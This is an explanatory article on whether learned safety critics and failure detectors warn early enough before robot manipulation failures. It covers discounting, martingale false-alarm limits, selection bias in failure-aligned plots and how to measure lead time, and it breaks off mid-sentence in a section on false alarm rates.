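# Do learned safety scores warn before robot manipulation fails? Evidence and how to test lead time

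## What a safety critic is and what it would mean for it to warn early

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a robot is to fail later, given its current state and the action it is about to take. Researchers developed it within reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, to keep robots away from dangerous actions while they practise. The function produces a number at every moment, so an operator can also log it and use it as a warning signal. It is an open question whether the number gets worse before a robot arm drops, spills or breaks something, and whether it does so early enough for anyone to act.

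In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues show one trained controller failing in several ways to pick up a square with a robot arm and put it on a peg. Sometimes the square slips out of the gripper early, sometimes late, and sometimes it reaches the peg but sits there tilted. Suppose a computer logs a safety score ten times a second during an attempt in which the square slips out at 3.0 seconds. A drop in the score at 2.2 seconds may leave time to stop the arm, but a drop at 3.3 seconds comes when a camera could already show the slip. On a plot of the whole attempt, the curves for these two cases look much the same, each flat and then falling steeply.

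The controller in such a case is usually a neural network, called a policy, that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the start to success, failure or timeout. Many policies predict several future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then computes a new chunk. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that starts from a network pretrained on images and text, so it can follow written instructions across many tasks. Chunks limit how precisely a warning can be timed. If a robot executes 25 actions from each chunk at 50 actions a second, a score that depends on the policy's internal activity updates only every half second.

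### The critic as a failure probability

The usual equation comes from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues. That paper now belongs to the history of the subject. All its experiments ran in simulation, the nearest to manipulation being a five-fingered hand that rotated a cube and failed when the cube fell off, and the authors left real manipulation to future work. The underlying idea is older still, since Geibel and Wysotzki had added a risk estimate to reinforcement learning by 2005. But the 2020 equation is the one that later work on safety critics took over:

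Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

- Q(s, a) is the failure score for state s and action a.
- I(s) is the failure indicator: 1 if the robot has failed in state s (the cube is off the hand), 0 otherwise.
- γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the score a little for every step between now and the failure.
- s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is the action the policy picks there.
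- E is the average over everything that could happen next, both in the physical world and in the policy's own choices.

The equation sets the score to 1 if the robot has failed, and otherwise to the discount times the score expected one step later. The factor (1 − I(s)) excludes anything after the first failure, which fits the assumption that a failure ends the rollout. The equation is a Bellman equation, meaning that it defines the value now in terms of the value one step later.

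For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side of the equation with a slightly older copy of the network. The result is the target, and the program adjusts the current network to shrink the squared difference between its output and that target. Suppose the cube falls at step 40 of a rollout and the discount is 0.9. Only step 40 carries a failure label, so its target is 1. Once the network has learned that value, the target for step 39 becomes 0.9, then the target for step 38 becomes 0.81, and so on back to about 0.35 at step 30. A single label thus raises the targets of earlier steps that nobody marked as dangerous. Training also averages across rollouts. If half of the recorded continuations from some grip lose the cube at the next step and the other half never do, the average target for that grip is 0.45.

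This backward spread separates a critic from a plain failure classifier. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning would suffice if the function only had to label a single timestep, but predicting a future failure requires reasoning over later steps. The spread is slow, however. In *λ-Reachability*, a study of falls and collisions in humanoid robots, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note that one-step updates carry safety information back only one step per update, and carry the network's early errors back too. They instead build targets from longer, randomly chosen stretches of the rollout.

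*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that this score equals the chance of any future violation when the discount is exactly 1. With a discount below 1, the score is not a probability, because it combines how likely a failure is with how near it is. In the example above, 0.35 could mean a certain drop ten steps away or a roughly two-in-five chance of a drop at the next step. The discount therefore also limits how long before a failure the score can rise.

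The score also depends on the policy, because it estimates failures under whatever controller chooses the later actions. The same grip may be safe under a careful policy and likely to fail under a clumsy one. Srinivasan and colleagues found that data from early, random policies could make a critic too pessimistic, because even a cautious action looks bad if reckless ones follow it. They therefore trained the critic on data from policies that it was already restraining. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) saw the same effect but welcomed it. Their critic, trained mostly on recorded violations, started out pessimistic and became less so as the robot gathered its own experience. Early pessimism is sensible while a robot is still learning, but it is a problem for a warning signal, because a score that is high from the first second doesn't show when things began to go wrong.

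All this early work used the critic to choose actions. Srinivasan and colleagues rejected actions whose score exceeded a limit, and Thananjeyan and colleagues handed control to a separate recovery policy. A critic can rank the available actions well even if changes in its score over time are a poor guide to when failure will occur, so fewer accidents in these experiments do not by themselves show that the critic warns early.

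### The critic as a worst future margin

Another family of critics stores a distance to failure where the 2020 critic stores a probability. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid a forbidden region. The starting point is a margin ℓ(s), positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has failed; for collisions this can simply be the clearance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the worst margin that still lies ahead. If the clearances over the rest of a movement are 5, 3, 1 and 4 centimetres, the value at the start is 1. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as

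V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The maximum means that the robot does its best from now on. A negative V(s) therefore marks a state from which the robot will fail whatever it does.

The hardware example is a Franka arm (a common research robot) that lifts an open bag of Skittles. After a hard yank on the bottom of the bag, there is a moment when no Skittles have reached the table yet, but neither slowing down nor tilting the bag can prevent the spill. Failure becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible, and this gap is the main theoretical reason to hope for a warning. However, if the value were exact, an alarm set at zero would sound only once failure was unavoidable, so a useful threshold has to be somewhat above zero.

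This problem is less severe for a value that follows one particular policy. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) replace the best possible action with the one the current policy would take. The states from which that policy stays safe are a subset of those from which some policy could, so its value turns negative no later than the best-effort value and possibly much sooner. A negative value then means that the current controller is going to fail, but a human or a better controller might still rescue the attempt. Rao and colleagues also contrast margin methods, which are based on the worst moment ahead, with methods that limit expected cumulative cost, which keep a robot safe on average. They credit Fisac and colleagues (2019) with the discount that made margin values learnable with the usual reinforcement-learning updates.

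A learned margin need not fall smoothly before a failure. Nobody can write a formula for the distance to a spill, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on images labelled safe or failed and used its output as ℓ. The training penalty is zero once safe images score above a fixed positive level and failed images score below the matching negative level. It doesn't require the score to decline gradually as the bag tips, so any early fall in the value has to come from the Bellman equation and the learned model that predicts the result of each action.

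A higher score means more danger in some papers and less in others. A failure score rises with danger, as the 2020 critic does, while a safety value falls, as the value in the Skittles experiment does, so a rise in a failure score is the same warning as a drop in a safety value. Chen and colleagues use the term "safety value" for a quantity whose positive values mean a violation, so by this convention it is a failure score.

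### Scores that look like critics on a plot

Most failure detectors for robot arms are not critics in either sense, but like critics they produce one number per timestep and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the failure score broadly enough to cover them all, noting that it need not strictly be a probability. The training differs, and it determines what an early rise in the score can mean.

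*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a VLA's internal features and is trained by labeling every timestep with the rollout's final outcome, success or failure. In a rollout that eventually fails, training therefore pushes the score up from the first step, even before anything has gone wrong. One version also adds a positive number to the score at every step, so the score always rises, even in successful rollouts. A detector that fit whole-rollout labels perfectly would still output the probability of eventual failure given everything so far. A critic with a discount of 1 estimates the same probability if both use the same policy and the same definition of failure. In practice the definitions tend to differ, because whole-rollout labels also count it as a failure when the robot runs out of time without reaching a dangerous state.

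Other detectors train on labels for individual moments. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) fits a network to a hand-designed risk curve that equals 0.5 at the last moment when an emergency stop still works and rises smoothly to 1 at the drop. This is a good way to build an alarm, but the score rises before failures because it was trained to, so it gives no evidence about whether safety critics warn early.

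Novelty scores are learned without examples of failure. Xu and colleagues train only on successful rollouts and measure how unfamiliar the present moment is. In one variant, a network learns on familiar data to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, and a large mismatch later indicates something new. But a robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. In one of the team's hardware tests, a person tugs at a towel while the robot folds it, and the robot sometimes recovers and finishes the job. *SAFE* raises the same objection for VLAs, which constantly meet tasks new to them and often complete them.

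Both *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues then set their thresholds by conformal prediction. This method uses the scores of held-out successful rollouts to set a threshold that a new successful rollout will cross with at most a chosen probability, provided that the new rollouts resemble the held-out ones. A plot of the score crossing its threshold can look the same regardless of how the score was produced.

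### Three claims about a warning

People who say that a score "predicts failure" may mean any of the following:

- The score tells failed rollouts from successful ones.
- The score changes before the failure.
- The score changes early enough for some action to help.

The usual measure of how well a score separates failed rollouts from successful ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A score read at the end of each rollout can reach a perfect AUROC even if it jumps only when the object is already lying on the table. In a simulated kitchen task in *SAFE*, the policy's internal features stay in the normal region while the attempt goes well and enter what the paper calls the "failure zone" when the robot drops a pot. This example shows good detection but not advance warning. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise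 the field's common evaluations for not measuring whether alarms precede the failure.

Measuring whether an alarm came before a failure requires marking when the failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the failure onset, the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs help. They count the share of failed rollouts with an alarm at or before onset, and report it with the false alarm rate because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every rollout would score 100 percent. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that its detector, at its most accurate setting, raises alarms before the average annotated onset, but an average can hide late alarms. If half the alarms in an experiment came four seconds early and half came two seconds late, the average would be one second early even though half the failures had no warning. The same paper also found that a detector's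 rank can depend on the measure. On OpenVLA, one of its three test policies, its detector ranked first at judging individual moments but slightly behind a rival at judging whole rollouts.

An alarm can precede the failure and still be useless. In Shangguan and colleagues' experiments, a robot carries a loose object on a flat plate at full speed, and past a certain point even an emergency stop cannot keep the object from sliding off. Suppose the object falls at 3.0 seconds and the last useful stop is at 2.6. An alarm at 2.8 seconds comes 0.2 seconds before the fall but 0.2 seconds too late to prevent it. The deadline also depends on the intervention, since a gentler response such as slowing down may have to start sooner than a full stop. The deadline can even come after the failure begins. If a gripper closes on empty air, an alarm a second later still leaves time to open the fingers and try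 again.

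## What probability theory says about a score before a failure

Even an error-free critic can warn late and raise false alarms, and its score can trend towards danger when nothing new has happened. These effects follow from the definition of the score, so deriving them requires no robot experiments.

### How the discount limits the warning time

Suppose a robot is certain to drop an object in exactly k steps. The Bellman equation multiplies the score by the discount γ once for every step before the failure, so the score now is γ^k. An alarm with threshold x sounds as soon as γ^k reaches x, which happens when

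k ≤ ln x / ln γ

If a controller runs at 20 steps a second and the alarm threshold is 0.3, a discount of 0.95 gives an alarm 23 steps before the drop, or about 1.2 seconds. A discount of 0.65 gives an alarm 2 steps before, or 0.1 seconds. Both critics are exact, so the difference comes entirely from the discount, which a programmer chose before training. The drop may have been certain long before either alarm.

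Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.7 and rejected actions with a score above 0.1. Even when failure is certain, the score exceeds that limit only 6 steps ahead. This may be enough for choosing the next action, but it leaves little time for a person to react.

Lowering the threshold does not compensate well for a small discount. With a discount of 0.65, the alarm would need a threshold of about 0.00005 to sound 23 steps before a failure, and a trained network is unlikely to be that precise.

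Uncertainty shortens the warning further. If the robot has an even chance of dropping the object at a known later step, and no new information arrives before then, the score is half of γ^k. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm comes 9 steps ahead, compared with 23 when the drop is certain. If the chance is one in four, the score never reaches 0.3 before the drop.

Discounting also makes the score rise on average before a failure. As long as no failure has occurred, the Bellman equation reduces to Q = γ · E[Q′], where γ is the discount and Q′ is the next score. The expected next score is therefore Q/γ, which is about 5 percent higher than the present score when the discount is 0.95. In the case of the certain drop, the score nearly triples in one second without any new information, because the failure is closer. The average in E[Q′] includes continuations in which the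 robot fails at the next step and the score jumps to 1, so a rollout that continues without failing can still have a flat or falling score. To remove the built-in rise from a plot, an analyst can multiply the score at step t by γ^t.

### A true probability moves only on news

With a discount of exactly 1, when the score is a true probability, the built-in rise disappears and the expected next score equals the present one. Such a process is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune during a series of fair bets. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, cites a theorem that the probability of any event, recalculated as information comes in, forms a martingale. Intuitively, a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate a second from now should already have raised it.

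An exact failure probability therefore has no trend predictable from what is already known. It changes when something uncertain is resolved, such as whether the gripper closes firmly on an object or only catches its edge. Getting through a risky moment safely lowers the probability, so the score tends to drift down in rollouts that succeed.

The martingale property also determines how often a perfect score gives false alarms. Aldous answers similar questions about elections by imagining a bet, and the same method works here. Suppose a policy fails in 20 percent of rollouts, so the score starts at 0.2, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Assume for now that the score moves continuously. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the rollout fails and always costs the current score. In each rollout, a gambler buys one ticket if the score reaches 0.5, at the moment it first does.

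A perfect score always equals the current probability of failure, so half of the rollouts that reach 0.5 go on to fail. Every failed rollout is among them, because its score must pass 0.5 on the way to 1. If 20 percent of rollouts fail, an alarm set at 0.5 therefore goes off in 40 percent of rollouts, and half of those succeed. These false alarms make up 20 percent of all rollouts, or 25 percent of the successful ones.

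Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, prove the general formula. If p₀ is the starting probability and x is a threshold above it, then

share of successful rollouts with an alarm = p₀/(1 − p₀) · (1 − x)/x

The formula gives these false alarm rates for an exact score:

| Starting failure probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
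|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 17% | 7.4% |

More training can't remove these false alarms, because the score is already perfect. The formula doesn't depend on sensor quality either. As long as the score moves continuously, better information changes only how early it crosses the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the score reaches it later, and no theorem guarantees enough time to stop the robot.

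Real scores move in steps and sometimes jump, in which case the formula gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner attribute the gap between this limit and the actual rate to scores that jump past the threshold and scores that reach it only when the outcome occurs. Both reduce false alarms, but only the first can give a robot operator advance warning. If a hard yank on an open bag makes a spill certain, an exact score can jump from 0.2 to 1 while the contents are still inside, which warns the operator before the spill. If the score instead stays at 0.2 until the contents hit the table, there are also no false alarms, but the operator gets no warning. A low false alarm rate therefore does not by itself show that a score warns before failure.

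### Labels built from the worst moment ahead

Critics that store a margin behave differently. One way to train them is to label each step of a finished rollout with the smallest margin from that step onwards, as *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does. For the earlier example with clearances of 5, 3, 1 and 4 centimetres, the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 4. Each later label is a minimum over fewer steps, and removing a number from a list can't lower its minimum, so the labels never fall during a recorded rollout. A lower label means more danger, so the labels never get worse as a failure approaches.

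Suppose a rollout ends in a drop and its worst margin, −1, comes at the last step. Every step then has the label −1. A critic that reproduced these labels perfectly would output −1 throughout, so its curve would not show when the trouble began.

The score drops only because the critic's inputs do not include the future. Consider two rollouts that begin with indistinguishable images, one with a worst margin of +1 and the other with −1. A critic trained to minimise squared error outputs their average, 0, for the shared opening. Once the images differ, the score rises to +1 in one rollout and falls to −1 in the other. The drop therefore marks when the coming failure became visible in the inputs. The robot may have made its mistake at that moment, or earlier, out of the camera's view.

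Discounting brings a slope back into these labels. In the training recipe in Ahmed and Begum's appendix, each label is the smaller of the current margin and 0.99 times the next label, and the last label is +1 for success or −1 for failure. If the earlier margins in a failed rollout were all comfortable, the label is about −0.37 a hundred steps before the end and falls steadily to −1. The discount creates this decline, which depends only on the number of steps left, although on a plot it looks like danger developing gradually. The label is also below zero from the first step, so an alarm set at zero would sound immediately.

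### Why curves aligned at the failure rise

A natural way to show a warning is to align the failed rollouts at the moment of failure and plot their average score. If the score is the exact probability of failure given the observations so far, this average rises as the observations add information, because the plot includes only rollouts that failed.

Suppose every rollout starts with a failure probability of 0.2. Halfway through, the robot grips an object. If the grip is good, failure becomes impossible and the score goes to 0. If it is poor, the score goes to 0.4. The two grips are equally common, so the average over all rollouts stays at 0.2. But all the failures come from poor grips, so the average over failed rollouts rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while the average over successful rollouts falls to 0.15. A plot of only the failed rollouts would look like a strong warning, but 60 percent of alarms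 at 0.4 would be false.

If p is the present score and v is the variance of its next value, the score rises on average by v/p in rollouts that later fail and falls by v/(1 − p) in those that succeed. A rollout whose score moves to q fails with probability q, so upward moves are over-represented among the failures. In the example, p is 0.2 and v is 0.04, which gives the rise of 0.2 and the fall of 0.05.

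The effect is a general feature of Bayesian updating. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) compares a forecaster, Alice, with an observer, Carroll, who already knows which state is true. Carroll should expect Alice to assign that state a higher probability than Alice herself expects to. A second *Posterior Probabilities* paper (2022) gives the version over time, in which each new observation raises the probability of the true state on average. Someone who plots only failed rollouts already knows the outcome, like Carroll, but the operator of a running robot, like Alice, does not.

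Ecologists face this problem when they look for signs that a lake or fishery is about to collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population in a constant environment. The population hovered around a stable size, but chance could push it below a threshold, after which it died out. This happened in 266 of 1,000 simulations. Boettiger and Hastings then computed two standard warning signs, growing variance and growing autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements), over the stretch just before each collapse. Both signs tended to rise more in the collapsed populations than in the full set, although none of the populations had been drifting towards a tipping point. A population that collapses by chance must cross the threshold through a quick string of losses, which looks like a trend.

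Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signs were wrong even though these populations did collapse, because a collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the forecast. The population was being pulled strongly back towards its stable size. They tested the point again after the ecologist Drake suggested using the pattern to forecast chance collapses. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they simulated a process with only one stable state, which therefore cannot tip into another, and picked out the runs with unusually large excursions. The same rising signs appeared before these excursions.

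*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, distinguishes the probability of a signal before a known transition from the probability of a transition after a signal. Plots aligned at the failure show the first, but an operator needs the second. Keeping every replicate, as Boettiger and Hastings recommend, avoids confusing the two. This is easier in robotics than in ecology because a laboratory can repeat a task many times and log the successes as well.

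Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose the scores in ten failed rollouts each jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in a single step, at different moments spread over the last second. The average score rises gradually over that second, even though no individual score does. Any claim that danger built up slowly therefore requires checking the individual curves.

### Failures without a precursor

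Some failures give no sign in advance. Suppose that at every step there is a 0.2 percent chance that a passer-by knocks the object out of the gripper, and nothing in the recording helps predict when. In a task without a fixed end, the score from an exact critic with a discount of 0.95 stays at about 0.04 until the knock, then jumps to 1. If the task lasts 100 steps and the discount is 1, the exact score starts at 0.18 and falls to about 0.10 by step 50, because fewer steps remain in which a knock could happen. A knock at step 50 would therefore come after a steady decline in the score.

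Mathematicians who study credit risk have names for this distinction, because lenders want to know whether a company's default will surprise them. A time is predictable if a sequence of earlier moments converges to it and an observer can recognise each one as it occurs. *Credit default prediction and parabolic potential theory* (2016) gives the example of a continuous quantity that reaches a boundary, since an observer can note when its distance from the boundary is 1, then one half, then one third, and so on. A cup sliding slowly towards the edge of a table in full view of a camera is similar. The opposite is a totally inaccessible time, which *Unexpected Default in an Information Based Model* (2016) describes as a default that occurs by surprise. A knock from a passer-by is an example.

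Whether a failure is a surprise can depend on the observer. As *Credit Bubbles in Arbitrage Markets* (2014) explains, a default that is predictable for someone who follows a company's value continuously can become totally inaccessible for someone who sees the value only occasionally. Likewise, an object that slips slowly inside a closed gripper might produce a clear trend on a touch sensor and nothing on a camera. The update rate also matters. If a score updates only every half second, as it can when the policy outputs its actions in chunks, a slip that begins and ends between two updates comes as a surprise even if the camera had a perfect view. A claim that a failure had no precursor should therefore name the sensors and the update rate.

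Even a predictable failure may leave very little time for a warning. The theory requires only that some earlier moments announce the event, and these may all lie within the last few milliseconds. Boettiger and Hastings point out that chance excursions in their models are rare but fast. The waiting time for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. If a robot's failures arise from an unlucky accumulation of small errors, something similar may hold, and the visible warning would be short even after hours of trouble-free operation.

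### What still holds for a learned critic

The result about surprises holds for every score, however it was trained. If a disturbance is independent of everything recorded before it, no function of the recording can rise more often before the disturbance than at comparable moments in other rollouts. Selection also remains a problem. The warning signs in the ecological simulations were not probabilities, but they still rose when only the collapses were examined. A learned score may also rise with elapsed time in every rollout, so a rise before failures need not mean that the score carries information.

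The exact false alarm rates do not carry over because they require a calibrated probability, meaning that 30 percent of moments with a score of 0.3 must lead to failure. A network can rank states well without meeting this condition. Ahmed and Begum report an AUROC of 99.3 percent for their critic but a calibration error of 0.37, which is large on a scale with a maximum of 1. Rankings are enough for an alarm whose threshold is set using held-out rollouts, but they do not justify reading a score of 0.5 as a 50 percent chance of failure.

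Pipping-Gamón and Wyner turn the formula into a test of whether a published score behaves like a true probability. They applied it to the highest live win probability that the sports network ESPN gave each losing team during a game. In 1,832 American football games, these peaks roughly matched the theory. In 8,261 basketball games, 13.1 percent of the peaks fell in the high range that should contain at most 10 percent. Overreaction to events on the court could explain this excess, as could smoothing, delays or a mismatch between the information in the model and the information that decides games. The same test would work on robot rollouts that nobody interrupted. Only an excess of high peaks counts against a score, because jumps in the score can make high peaks rarer even when it is exact.

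A learned score can also depart from a martingale because the critic lacks memory. The theorem assumes that information accumulates, but many critics receive only the current observation. If the gripper briefly hides a badly held object, a critic without memory loses the evidence, and its score returns to normal until the object is visible again. Someone who had watched the rollout from the start could predict these changes in the score.

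The discount calculation holds only as far as the critic is accurate. Suppose a learned score is always 0.1 too high. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm for a failure that is certain to happen comes 31 steps ahead instead of 23. The same error also pushes more successful rollouts over the threshold, so a longer lead time is evidence of a better critic only if the false alarm rate has stayed the same.

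When a critic is trained on minimum labels, a drop in its learned score no longer marks when the information arrived. Evidence of a bad grip may be in the images for a second before the score responds. On training rollouts, the score can also drop too early, because the network may identify an individual recording by its lighting or the position of an object and output the memorised label from the first step. Only rollouts that the network was not trained on can show when its score really changes.

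A change of policy can reverse the trend. Suppose a critic was trained for a clumsy policy that has a 2 percent chance of dropping the object at each of 50 steps, while the policy now running has a 0.2 percent chance. In the nine out of ten rollouts that succeed, the score starts at 0.64 and declines as steps pass without a drop. With the policies swapped, the score starts at 0.10 although 64 percent of rollouts will fail, and it keeps declining until the drop. A value that assumes the best possible action, like the one in the Skittles experiment, normally doesn't match the policy that is running. It can fall simply because the policy chose a worse action than the best one available.

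This kind of mismatch can arise within a single training method. Srinivasan and colleagues collected their critic's data with a restrained policy but computed its targets with actions from the unrestrained one, because the early critic rejected most safe actions. An alarm that stops the robot also changes the policy, and it prevents any failure that would have shown the alarm was right. The cleanest comparison with theory therefore comes from shadow mode, in which the computer logs the score without changing the robot's behaviour.

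## Choosing the failure event and measuring lead time

A shadow-mode log shows when the alarm sounded, but measuring lead time also requires a reference event, and a single rollout usually contains several candidates. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup. The alarm sounds at 4.0 seconds. The cup starts to slip at 4.3 seconds and drops at 4.9, and the arm continues with an empty gripper until the program times out at 20 seconds.

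| Reference event | Time of the event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slip | 4.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Drop | 4.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Timeout | 20 s | 16 s |

The alarm is the same in every row. Even an alarm at 6 seconds, with the cup already on the table, would have a 14-second lead time if the timeout counted as the failure. A lead time is therefore close to meaningless unless the failure event is named.

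### Physical events, onsets and timeouts

Drops, spills and collisions are the easiest failure events to justify, because they are the harm a warning is supposed to prevent and sensors can often timestamp them. They still need a precise definition. An object takes about 0.25 seconds to fall 30 centimetres, so measuring to the moment it lands instead of the moment it leaves the gripper adds that much to the lead time. A spill could start with the first drop of liquid or when a puddle forms.

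Physical events also tend to come late. In their survey of manipulation safety, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that counts of collisions and slips do not show when the risk first appeared or whether an intervention came before the harm. Failure onset is closer to the cause and usually precedes the drop or collision, so lead times measured to onset are shorter and more conservative. They are also less precise. If two annotators place the start of the cup's slip 0.3 seconds apart, the 0.3-second lead time in the table could be zero.

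No single moment clearly marks a stall, so evaluators have to define it with a rule such as "no progress for five seconds". If they time the stall from the end of those five seconds, the wait inflates the lead time. If the robot gets stuck at 6 seconds, the stall is timed at 11. An alarm at 8 seconds then has a lead time of 3 seconds, although the robot had already been stuck for 2. Timing the stall from the start of the five seconds fixes this.

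The timeout depends on a limit the experimenter chose. With a limit of 40 seconds, the lead time in the example would be 36 seconds. That number is useful only for calculating how much robot time an early abort would save, not for judging whether the warning came early enough to prevent the drop. For prevention, the best reference is the last useful stop, though finding it requires replaying the failure with interventions at different moments.

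### Violations inside successful rollouts

Kim and colleagues note that a rollout may count as a success despite unstable grasps, excessive forces or near misses. They also note that a robot that detects a risk early and avoids harm may fail its task safely.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such violations are in simulation. Its safety rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One rule requires a grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object, and another requires a released object to come to rest. A program checks the rules at every timestep, logs each violation, and starts checking again once the robot has recovered.

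In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, 29 to 42 percent of rollouts broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. In LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, the range was 3 to 27 percent. Huang and colleagues also counted violations per opportunity, meaning per grasp, release or other event to which a rule applies. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but successful rollouts had between 0.7 and 4.1 violations per hundred opportunities. In plating and serving tasks, successful rollouts had about 10 violations per hundred opportunities, compared with 6 for all rollouts.

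Some of these violations are breaches of kitchen hygiene rules rather than near-accidents, and the task scripts themselves cause some of the contamination. The checking program also reads exact object positions and contacts from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. The results still show that an analyst can't assume that nothing went wrong in a successful rollout.

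The choice of failure event affects how many alarms count as false. Suppose an alarm sounds just before a grasp becomes unstable, and the robot then recovers and finishes the task. The alarm is false if the event is task failure, but true if the event is an unstable grasp. An analyst who chooses a safety violation as the event therefore has to sort the rollouts by whether that violation occurred, regardless of whether the task succeeded.

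Violations can also repeat within a rollout. RoboCasa365 rollouts with at least one collision violation averaged 3.1 to 4.5 violations, depending on the policy. If an alarm gets credit for any later event, an alarm at 2 seconds counts as predicting a collision at 18 seconds, and a monitor that sounds often will get credit for early warnings by chance. Counting only the first event in each rollout avoids most of this problem. Another option is to match an alarm only to events within a fixed window, such as the next five seconds.

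### Lead time as a distribution

With the event fixed, each failed rollout that raised an alarm has a lead time:

lead time = time of the event − time of the alarm

A robot needs a certain minimum lead, r, for its intervention to work. The most useful summary of a monitor is the share of failures that it flags at least that far ahead:

timely share = (failed rollouts with lead time ≥ r) / (all failed rollouts)

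Failures without an alarm stay in the denominator. A plot of this share for every r from zero upwards shows how many failures had any advance warning and how quickly that number falls as the required lead time grows.

Many reports average the lead time over only the failures that the monitor detected, which inflates the average for monitors that miss the hard cases. Suppose ten rollouts fail. Monitor A warns 2.0 seconds ahead in five of them and 0.5 seconds ahead in the other five, so its average lead time is 1.25 seconds. Monitor B gives the same warnings in the first five and misses the rest, so its average is 2.0 seconds even though it detected half as many failures. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to respond, A warns in time for 100 percent of the failures and B for 50 percent.

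A monitor that raises alarms too readily can also score well on lead time. An alarm at the first step of every rollout would give the longest possible lead without using any sensor data. Real detectors show a milder trade-off between lead time and false alarms. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2023) describes a model with an average lead of 1.79 seconds and a false positive rate of 0.27. Raising its alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed the false positives and cut the average lead to 1.66 seconds.

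What a monitor is trained to predict also affects its lead time. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, varied how far ahead its monitors had to predict. Longer horizons consistently gave longer leads but did not always catch more failures. The longest leads came from monitors with no time limit, which predicted only that a run would eventually fail, not that failure was close. A robot monitor trained on whole-rollout labels could show a long lead for the same reason.

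A fair comparison therefore sets the same limit on false alarms for every monitor and counts only timely alarms. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this in simulated household tasks. Its monitor predicts what the camera should show if the robot's planned actions go as intended, and the risk score rises when the actual images keep deviating from the prediction. With a target of false alarms in 5 percent of episodes, the monitor scored 77.9 percent on the paper's measure of timely detection, compared with 48.6 percent for a version that ignored the actions and 37.9 percent for a version with shuffled actions. Because all three had the same target, a looser alarm setting is unlikely to explain the gap.

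Some studies report the alarm time as a fraction of the rollout's length, which makes short and long tasks comparable, but the fraction depends on when the recording ends. In the cup example, the alarm at 4.0 seconds comes 20 percent of the way through the rollout if it runs to the timeout, but 82 percent if it ends at the drop. A detector can therefore appear to warn much earlier only because the recordings of failed rollouts continue for longer.

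When experimenters cause the failure, for example by pushing the robot, they can also measure response time, which is the time from the disturbance to the alarm. Unlike lead time, it can be measured even if someone catches the robot before it falls. A short response time does not guarantee a useful warning, because the failure may follow the disturbance almost at once.

### Why AUROC and AUPRC do not measure timing

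The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures detected against the share of successes with a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are true (precision) against the share of failures detected (recall).

Neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC measures lead time. If a researcher gives each rollout a single score, such as its peak, both can be perfect even if the score jumps only after the object has fallen.

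Scoring individual moments accounts for some timing, since the researcher can label the last second before each failure as positive and everything else as negative. But the result depends on the length of that window, and it still averages over moments. A monitor that perfectly detects only the last 0.3 seconds before every failure can score well, yet its warnings come too late for a robot that needs 0.5 seconds to respond.

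The AUPRC also depends on how common failures are. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPRC roughly equals the share of rollouts that fail. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore poor on a test set where half the rollouts fail and very good on one where 5 percent do.

### False alarms and the share of alarms that are true

The usual false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm. An operator also cares about how many alarms arrive in an hour, which depends on the length of the task. If p is the share of rollouts that fail, f is the false alarm rate and T is the length of a rollout in seconds, then a robot that works without breaks and gives at most one alarm per rollout produces

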